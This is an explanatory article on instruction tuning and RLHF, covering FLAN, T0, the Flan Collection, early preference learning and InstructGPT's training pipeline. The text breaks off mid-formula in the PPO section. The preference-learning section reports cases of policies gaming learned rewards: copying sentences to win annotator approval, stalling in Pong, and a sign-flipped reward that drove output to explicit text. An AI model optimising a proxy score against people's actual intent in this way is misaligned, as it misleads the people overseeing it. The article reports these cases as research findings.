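# Instruction tuning and RLHF: the standard way of turning language models into assistants, 2021 to 2024

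## Pretrained language models and the ways to fine-tune them

Between 2021 and 2024, instruction tuning combined with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard way to turn a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The process starts with a model already trained on a very large amount of raw text. Instruction tuning trains this model to imitate good answers to written instructions. RLHF then trains it on people's judgements of which answer is better.

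### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, "unhelpful" might split into "un", "help" and "ful". Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The Google model used in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

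The probabilities come from *pretraining*. The training program feeds the model web pages, books and code, and at each position compares the model's output with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token a little more probable. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that pretraining usually uses from 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that laboratories gather 10 to 20 times as much data as they use.

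Next-token probabilities also give a probability for a whole answer, and most of the methods in this field manipulate that quantity. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi$ for the model. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is to say: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the marker that ends the text 0.9. The whole answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities even when every step is likely (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about one in 38,000), so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

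Language models need no extra mechanism to answer questions. Kasy (2026), in *Large Language Models and Transformers*, describes both question answering and translation as conditional distributions, that is, the probability of one sequence of tokens given another. But the conditional distribution that a model learns from the web is often the wrong one.

### A base model and an assistant, given the same words

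A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, responds to the same prompt with "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

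Both models have learned the fact, but the base model has produced text that might well follow those words on a web page, including the stray text that web pages contain.

Sometimes the continuation contains no answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares output from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, with an answer from its newly trained assistant model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 returned "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. On the web, a line that looks like an exercise is quite likely to be followed by another exercise. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on some random webpage.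 Ivison's *Language Model Post-Training* gives a simpler example, in which "What is 2+2?" is continued with more arithmetic questions.

Prompting can get round some of this. If the user first writes out a few questions with their answers, the most probable continuation of the next question is an answer. But finding a good lead-in takes work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that two team members each spent an hour with GPT-3, competing to find the best text to put before an instruction. A year later, OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that the base model needed prompt engineering even to get it to answer questions. The contrast between base models and assistants has softened somewhat since then. Lambert remarks that base models are becoming more flexible as laboratories improve the mixture of pretraining data and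 add further training towards the end of pretraining.

### Post-training and its vocabulary

Instead of relying on clever prompting, developers can change the model. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, on less data and usually for a narrower purpose. *Post-training* is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into the released one. For example, Tülu 3 405B is Llama 3.1 405B Base with post-training.

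The term "post-training" is newer than the practice it describes. In January 2022 OpenAI wrote of "fine-tuning" GPT-3. Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that "post-training" originated inside OpenAI and had its first prominent public use with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. In the abstract of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI credits a "post-training alignment process" with better factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, and in the announcement it refers to "RLHF post-training". The claim that the term originated inside OpenAI relies on Lambert's account alone.

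Fine-tuning mainly uses two kinds of data. A *demonstration* is a prompt paired with an example answer for the model to imitate, such as a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue and a good sentence written by a person. A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. In Lambert's example, also about the sky, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and says that the air scatters the shorter, blue wavelengths more, while the other says that "light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the record consists of the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Comparisons are attractive largely because annotators don't have to write anything, and it is easier to say which of two poems is better than to write a good one.

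The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Lambert's example is a thermostat whose policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and otherwise leave it off. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself. A *reward* is a number that measures how good the result is. For example, the thermostat could receive a positive reward whenever the room is near its target temperature.

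Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so the reward is learned from preference comparisons. A *reward model* is trained on many of these comparisons to take a prompt and an answer and output a score. It might give the Rayleigh sentence 2.1 and the vague one 0.3. Only the difference between the scores is meaningful. A larger difference means a higher predicted chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and adding ten to every score would change nothing. The reward model stands in for the annotators and can score answers none of them has seen, but those scores can be wrong.

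Because the reward model can be wrong, developers usually keep the policy (the model being trained) close to the model it started from, called the *reference model*. They measure how far the two have separated with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To estimate it, they sample answers from the policy, subtract the log of each answer's probability under the reference model from the log of its probability under the policy, and average the results. For example, if a question's only possible answers are "yes" and "no" and both models give each answer a probability of one half, the divergence is zero. If the policy then moves to 90 per cent "yes", the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51 instead, so the divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people often call it "KL distance". Developers subtract a multiple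 of the divergence, called the *KL penalty*, from the reward.

### SFT, instruction tuning and RLHF are different kinds of thing

These three names often appear side by side, as if they were rival products. They do not belong to the same category.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is defined by its loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that is small when the model gives high probability to the answers in the data. This is the pretraining objective applied to pairs of prompts and answers, typically with different settings for things like the size of each update. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines SFT in the same way, but it also describes the dataset as "expert-written demonstrations", which is narrower than the practice, since much SFT data is the output of other models. The loss places no restriction on who wrote the answers or what they are about,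 so a hospital that fine-tunes a model only on its own radiology reports is doing SFT.

*Instruction tuning* is SFT on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction, with the aim of producing a model that follows instructions it has not seen before. Wei and colleagues introduced the term for "finetuning language models on a collection of datasets described via instructions". One of their experiments compares it with a control that leaves out the instructions. In the instruction-tuned version, the input asks the model to translate "The dog runs" into French, and the target is the French sentence. In the control, the input is only the English sentence, and the target is the same. Both versions are SFT with the same loss, but the control is ordinary training on many tasks at once because it has no instructions.

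Many texts do not distinguish instruction tuning from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) groups them under "Instruction tuning / supervised fine-tuning", and Lambert's textbook similarly uses the abbreviation "IFT/SFT". This is harmless for a first training stage on a broad mixture of requests, where the two are the same, but confusing for later stages. In *rejection sampling*, for example, developers generate several answers to each prompt, keep the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on it with the SFT loss. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 both include such a stage. A reader who takes "SFT" to mean "imitating human demonstrations" will misread a report that says a model had SFT at that point, because the answers were selected using a learned reward.

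In the strict sense, *RLHF* is a pipeline in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model. Lambert's textbook describes the procedure as training several models in sequence and then linking them together. SFT usually supplies the starting point, so descriptions of "RLHF" often include it.

The term "RLHF" is also used more broadly. OpenAI's 2022 post used it for the whole procedure behind its new models, including the demonstrations. Lambert recalls that in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, much of the general interest in post-training went under the name "RLHF". Others use the term for any training on preferences. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes RLHF as using human rankings of answers to guide further training. Taken literally, that would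 include *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The word "human" is also now used loosely, since much of the feedback comes from AI models.

From here on, "RLHF" means only reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on people's comparisons. "Preference tuning" is a broader term that also covers DPO and related methods. "Post-training" is broader still. Lambert's current definition of it includes SFT, preference tuning, and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and the reward doesn't depend on a model of human preferences.

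### The recipe in outline

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by combining existing techniques into what later researchers treat as the standard method. It requires a base model, a collection of prompts resembling what users will ask, and a team of annotators.

Annotators first write answers to some of the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations produces a model that attempts what it is asked to do and is already usable as an assistant. This model later serves as both the starting point of the policy and the reference model.

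The next step is to train a reward model. The SFT model generates several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and annotators rank the answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The developers then copy the SFT model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They train this new model until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher scores.

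The last step is reinforcement learning, which runs without the annotators. The policy, which starts out identical to the SFT model, generates an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty for any drift from the reference model. The *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of well-scored answers more probable and those of poorly scored answers less so, in steps small enough to keep the training stable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Afterwards, the developers can have the annotators compare answers from the improved policy, train a new reward model on those comparisons and run the reinforcement learning again.

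## Instruction tuning on public language tasks, 2021 to early 2023

Long before anyone trained assistants, researchers had built labelled datasets for hundreds of language tasks. These included film reviews marked positive or negative, passages with questions and answers, and sentences with their translations. Researchers usually fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset, so each model was good at only one task. Instruction tuning began as a way to reuse these datasets by rewriting them all as requests in plain English and training one model on all of them.

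FLAN (short for Finetuned Language Net), which Wei and colleagues trained at Google in 2021, was an early large test of this idea.

### How FLAN turned datasets into instructions

The FLAN team sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten *templates* by hand. A template is a short instruction with gaps for the data.

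One of the clusters is *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. In Wei and colleagues' example, the premise is that the Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov spent a record 438 days in space between 1994 and 1995. The hypothesis is "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space", and the dataset labels the pair "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. In one template, the premise comes first, followed by a question about whether we can conclude the hypothesis from the paragraph above. In another, the question "Can we infer the following?" comes between the premise and the hypothesis. A third starts with the instruction, followed by the premise and hypothesis, each labeled as such. The target answer is "yes" each time, and the training program picks a template at random for each example. Up to three of a dataset's ten templates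 reverse the task, so a sentiment dataset, for instance, also produces requests to write a film review.

Classification prompts end with the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the permitted answers. Earlier work had compared the model's probability for "yes" with its probability for "no", but a model can spread its probability over many ways of agreeing, so "yes" may score lower than "no" even when agreement is more probable overall. The list shows the model which words to use.

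The base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning took 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 250 million tokens in total, roughly one ten-thousandth of the pretraining data.

The test depends on what counts as a new task, since a model trained on one set of film reviews will probably do well on another. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole clusters. To test inference, they trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters. They also left the paraphrase datasets out of its training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one implies the other.

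### Results on unseen tasks

A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the request, while a *few-shot* prompt adds a few worked examples. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For each dataset, these counts use the template that did best on a small labelled sample, which is a little generous for a result described as zero-shot.

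The comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative, because the two models differ only in the fine-tuning. LaMDA-PT could not follow FLAN's prompts. Given "The dog runs" and a request to translate it into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The team therefore gave it GPT-3's prompts, which are written as text to be continued. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset where guessing scores 50 per cent, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0 zero-shot and FLAN averaged 92.6. But LaMDA-PT reached 92.3 with five worked examples in its prompt, so it already had the ability and only needed to be shown the task. On the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, examples did not help LaMDA-PT (39.6 without, 39.0 with). FLAN scored 47.7, so fine-tuning seems to have added something there that examples in the prompt could not.

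FLAN gained little on tasks already framed as sentence completion. Across seven datasets of commonsense reasoning and *coreference* (working out what a pronoun refers to), it beat LaMDA-PT on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely next sentence in a description, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being largely redundant when the task is the same as the pretraining objective.

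### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues then varied one factor at a time, in experiments known as *ablations*. They held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose from 49.9 with one training cluster to 63.5 with seven, without levelling off. Only the sentiment cluster added nothing. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the score by almost ten points. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised the team because they had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to any one wording.

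A control model fine-tuned on inputs and outputs without instructions averaged 37.3 over four held-out clusters, against 55.2 for FLAN. This gap somewhat overstates the value of instructions, because the control was given instructions at test time after seeing none in fine-tuning. A fairer control, which replaced the instruction with the names of the task and dataset in both training and testing, averaged 47.0. So about eight points of FLAN's score came from phrasing the tasks as natural requests rather than just naming them.

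The effect of model size was less expected. Instruction tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions.

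### T0 and the disagreement over model size

A month after FLAN, the open research collaboration BigScience released T0, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021). The method is nearly the same as FLAN's, but the model is much smaller, at 11 billion parameters, and 36 people at 24 institutions contributed the prompts in response to an open call. The organisers encouraged variety. One prompt is written from the viewpoint of an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are the same and can be merged. BigScience trained a single model with inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word applies) all held out.

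T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score over all prompts because, they argued, picking the best prompt leaks information from the test. They also tried ten of their prompts with GPT-3 on one inference dataset, and nine gave roughly chance accuracy. T0 was weak on HellaSwag, as FLAN had been. When the team removed the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median score rose from 33.7 to 57.9, which is good evidence that instructions add nothing to a completion task and can even lower scores.

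The two projects got different results on model size. Tuning improved T0's base model at 11 billion parameters and also at 3 billion, which is well below the size at which FLAN's tuning hurt performance. Sanh and colleagues point to two differences that might explain this. First, T0 started from Google's T5, an *encoder-decoder* model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. T5 was pretrained mostly to fill in gaps in text, and only later to predict what comes next. Second, T0's prompts were longer and more inventive than FLAN's. The difference in prompts could also explain why going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, while FLAN's extra templates had almost no effect.

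Neither team ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations. Later work showed that small models can benefit from instruction tuning, but it also used T5. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five sizes of T5 on increasing numbers of tasks, and all but the smallest kept improving on unseen tasks until every training task had been added. FLAN's result is therefore weak evidence for any general minimum size.

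### From 61 tasks to 1,836

If breadth helps, the obvious next step is to add more tasks. The table lists the main collections, with task counts mostly from Longpre and colleagues. They warn that each project defines "task" differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| Collection | Released | Tasks | Examples | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 61 | 620,000 | BART (140 million parameters) |
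| FLAN | September 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | LaMDA-PT (137 billion) |
| P3 | October 2021 | 62 | 12 million | T0 (3 and 11 billion) |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | April 2022 | 1,616 | 5 million | Tk-Instruct (up to 13 billion) |
| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | Flan-T5, Flan-PaLM (up to 540 billion) |
| xP3 | November 2022 | 71 | 81 million | BLOOMZ, mT0 (300 million to 176 billion) |
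| OPT-IML Bench | December 2022 | about 2,200 | 18 million | OPT-IML (30 and 175 billion) |

Natural Instructions came out a few months before FLAN. Its creators noticed that many datasets already had instructions, written for the crowdworkers who had produced the data. The paper that introduced Natural Instructions, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), describes itself as the first to show that instructions improve generalisation across tasks.

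*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the successor to *Natural Instructions*, collected 1,616 tasks in 55 languages from 88 contributors through a public appeal on GitHub. Each task has examples of correct and incorrect answers and a definition, which averages 57 words, compared with eight for FLAN's instructions. Performance on unseen tasks rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks was multiplied by a given factor, up to the 757 available for English. Training on more than 64 examples per task brought no further improvement. A T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks, which scored 48.4.

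Those scores are *ROUGE-L*, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. The team's 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on unseen English tasks, well above the 52.1 of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The comparison favors Tk-Instruct because its training tasks, like the test tasks, each gave a definition followed by two worked examples. At this stage, how well a model followed instructions depended a great deal on whether their format was familiar. T0, which had trained on prompts in another style, scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of a T5 with no instruction tuning. In a smaller experiment, a model that Wang and colleagues trained on one worked example per task, without definitions, scored 43.9 when tested in that format and 22.1 when given only a definition.

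BigScience extended instruction tuning beyond English with xP3, a multilingual dataset with English prompts. The resulting models, listed in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), include BLOOMZ, with up to 176 billion parameters, and mT0, with up to 13 billion. Meta's collection had the most tasks. According to *OPT-IML* (2022), instruction tuning improved Meta's 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter OPT models on four existing instruction benchmarks, but the tuned models still trailed Google's on harder tests.

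Google's second collection, Flan 2022, combined FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with some dialogue and programming data. It also included *chain-of-thought* examples, in which the target answer gives the reasoning before the result. Google used the collection to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) reports an average gain of 9.4 per cent for the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters.

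### Ablations on the Flan Collection

Because studies used different base models, model sizes and datasets, it was hard to tell why one collection worked better than another. Longpre and colleagues used the same base model throughout (a 3-billion-parameter T5) and changed only the fine-tuning data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 50.3 zero-shot after training on Flan 2022. It scored 46.1 with P3, 41.4 with the original FLAN data and 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 25 times as many tasks as FLAN.

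They then removed parts of the method one at a time. BIG-Bench Hard, the other test in the table, is a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people.

| Training data for the 3-billion-parameter T5 | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
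| No input inversion | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| No few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |

*Input inversion* swaps question and answer, so a dataset for answering questions also becomes one for writing a question to fit a given answer. This takes little effort and creates new kinds of task without new data. Removing it made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on, but lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points, more than any other change.

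Most earlier teams had written all their templates for one kind of prompt, either zero-shot or few-shot. Longpre and colleagues found that making a tenth of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot results by more than two points, although zero-shot results on BIG-Bench Hard were slightly better without the few-shot templates. They had expected a trade-off from mixing the two kinds, especially in a small model.

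Balancing means choosing how often to sample from each source. To find good proportions, the team started with an equal mixture and left out one source at a time. Dropping Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 1,600 tasks, lowered MMLU by only half a point, from 47.3 to 46.8. Dropping the P3 datasets that were not already in FLAN lowered it by 2.6 points. The number of tasks in a collection is evidently a poor guide to its value when many of them come from one source in one format.

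The comparison with OPT-IML supports this. Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML on zero-shot MMLU (50.3 against 49.1), even though about 94 per cent of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the variety of Flan 2022's templates explains the gap, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

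### Tasks with known answers

All these projects scored a model by comparing its output with an answer already in the dataset, using exact match, ranking of the options or word overlap. This made experiments easy to run and repeat, which is why the ablations are much more thorough than those for most later post-training methods. It also limited the research to requests with a known answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lean towards short responses. Such a benchmark can measure whether a model classifies a complaint correctly, but not whether people would be happy with the reply it drafts to the customer, or whether it explains things clearly, admits ignorance or declines a dangerous request.

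FLAN scored well on benchmarks but did not always do what a user wanted. It failed when asked for the second word of a sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

Longpre and colleagues left out human feedback partly because little of that data was public. They read the evidence as showing that training on it gave strong results on open-ended requests, with some loss of performance on conventional benchmarks. They considered it an open question how well models could do without people's demonstrations or ratings. Some groups were already trying to widen the range of requests with instructions written by language models. OpenAI had compared the FLAN and T0 datasets with human demonstrations, using annotators as judges.

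## From preference learning to InstructGPT, 2017 to 2022

Training on people's judgements began with simulated robots and video games. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, got it to work well for summaries in 2020, and then extended it to a wide range of requests in InstructGPT.

### Comparing clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using human judgements of which of two attempts looked better. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a one-legged robot for doing a backflip, or to steer the robot through one by hand, but anyone can compare two attempts. While the robot practised, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better of each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the policy learned to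 score well on the reward model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

In the reward model, the difference between two clips' total predicted rewards gives the chance that a person will prefer the first, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. InstructGPT's reward model is based on the same assumption.

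On eight standard robot tasks, a policy trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the task's true reward. On Atari, a policy trained with 5,500 comparisons matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but not on others, and in Qbert it never got past the first level.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. They also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model was trained only on clips of clumsy early play and learned only part of what the game rewards. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points without ever scoring any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

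A policy that starts out badly causes a similar problem, because its clips all look alike and choosing between them provides little information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) dealt with this by combining comparisons with demonstrations. InstructGPT later used a version of this combination, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

### From clips to text

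*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Annotators saw the start of a passage and four continuations, and picked the best. The team trained the policy with PPO and, following earlier work on dialogue and music, added a KL penalty to keep its output close to normal English. Without the penalty, a smaller model trained to sound positive produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

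Training a model on simple matters of style took only 5,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred the trained model to the original 88 per cent of the time when the goal was happy continuations, and 86 per cent when it was vivid ones.

Summarisation went worse, with the policy mostly copying even after 60,000 comparisons. It took 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries straight from the posts, and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries straight from the articles. Annotators still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four answers about 60 per cent of the time, but with the annotators less than half the time. The reinforcement learning had successfully optimised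 something the researchers didn't want.

In one training run, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible score. Annotators had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing nothing else.

### Summaries that people preferred to their own

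A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit posts with larger models and supervised the annotators much more closely. They trained the annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, because quality had been hard to control when labels had to arrive continuously. Annotators now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

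The team followed the same steps later used for InstructGPT, starting from models built like GPT-3. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and the team trained the reward model on about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries.

The researchers had three objections to stopping after SFT. The SFT loss does not distinguish between making up a fact and harmlessly choosing a different synonym. It pushes the model to imitate every summary in the data, including the bad ones. During training, the model always continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own, so it can drift into text unlike anything it was trained on.

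One of their measurements supports this. Given two summaries from the models trained on human feedback, the SFT model gave the one annotators preferred a higher probability no more than half the time. The reward model scored the preferred summary higher 62 per cent of the time.

Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a purely supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, but its summaries were also longer, which accounted for about a third of its lead over a supervised model of the same size. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' about 65 per cent of the time.

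Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against an SFT baseline given the same annotation effort. Their supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while trained annotators spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. A fair test would have spent the same hours on writing excellent summaries for SFT, but the researchers judged that too expensive. Their results therefore show that training on comparisons can make a model outperform the people it first imitated, but not that comparisons are a better use of annotators' time than good demonstrations.

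### InstructGPT's annotators and prompts

InstructGPT extended this procedure from one task to anything that OpenAI's customers might type. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered delicate requests.

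Real instructions were scarce at first because users of plain GPT-3 had learned not to write them. So the annotators wrote the first prompts, and OpenAI trained an early model on their demonstrations. It then put this model in the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and collected the prompts customers typed there, telling them that their prompts could be used for training. The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts, took at most 200 prompts per user and used some customers' prompts only for testing.

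| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by annotators | Written by customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row slightly overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because some annotators wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned each of these into several training prompts by varying the examples shown.

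### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the model's loss on demonstrations it had not seen was already rising, a sign of *overfitting* that would normally be a reason to stop. But further training still improved the reward model's scores and the annotators' ratings. The model was evidently getting better at answering requests even as it got worse at predicting the exact words of new demonstrations. The researchers therefore used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT model.

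For the reward model, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the other. The loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The two answers about the blue sky scored 2.1 for Rayleigh scattering and 0.3 for "stuff", a difference of 1.8. Since $\sigma(1.8)$ is about 0.86, the model predicts an 86 per cent chance that an annotator will prefer the first. If the annotator does, the loss is $-\log 0.86$, or about 0.15, and training changes little. If the annotator prefers the vague answer, which the model gave only a 14 per cent chance, the loss is about 1.95, and training pushes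 the two scores about six times as hard in the opposite direction.

The loss for a prompt is the average over all its pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because when a prompt has nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs. Keeping a prompt's pairs in one training step prevented the overfitting and took less computation, since the model had to read each answer only once.

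OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training and would have made PPO require much more compute. Since only differences between scores matter, the researchers also shifted the scores so that those of the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero.

### What one PPO update does

The policy started from a copy of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the demonstrations for two epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in. This copy was also the reference model. OpenAI used the 16-epoch SFT model only for comparison.

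Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each made up of one prompt and one answer, and the policy answered each prompt about eight times. The episodes came in 500 rounds of 512, and each round went as follows.

1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 prompts, drawing every token according to its own probabilities. The program records those probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program credits this score to the end of the answer and charges a KL penalty at each token, equal to 0.02 times the gap between the policy's log probability and the reference model's. For example, a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model costs about 0.03. A hundred such tokens would cost 3.2, which is more than the whole difference between the two answers about the sky.
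3. A second model, the *value function*, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. It starts as a copy of the reward model. The program compares the estimates with the rewards that actually followed, and the result for each token is its *advantage*. A positive advantage means that the answer turned out better than expected from that point on. Without this step, every token in an answer to an easy prompt would get credit merely because easy prompts produce high scores.
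4. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so.
5. The value function trains on the same results to improve its estimates. The program then discards the answers, and the updated policy writes new ones.

PPO's particular contribution is a limit on the fourth step. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by the one recorded in the first step, and $A$ its advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

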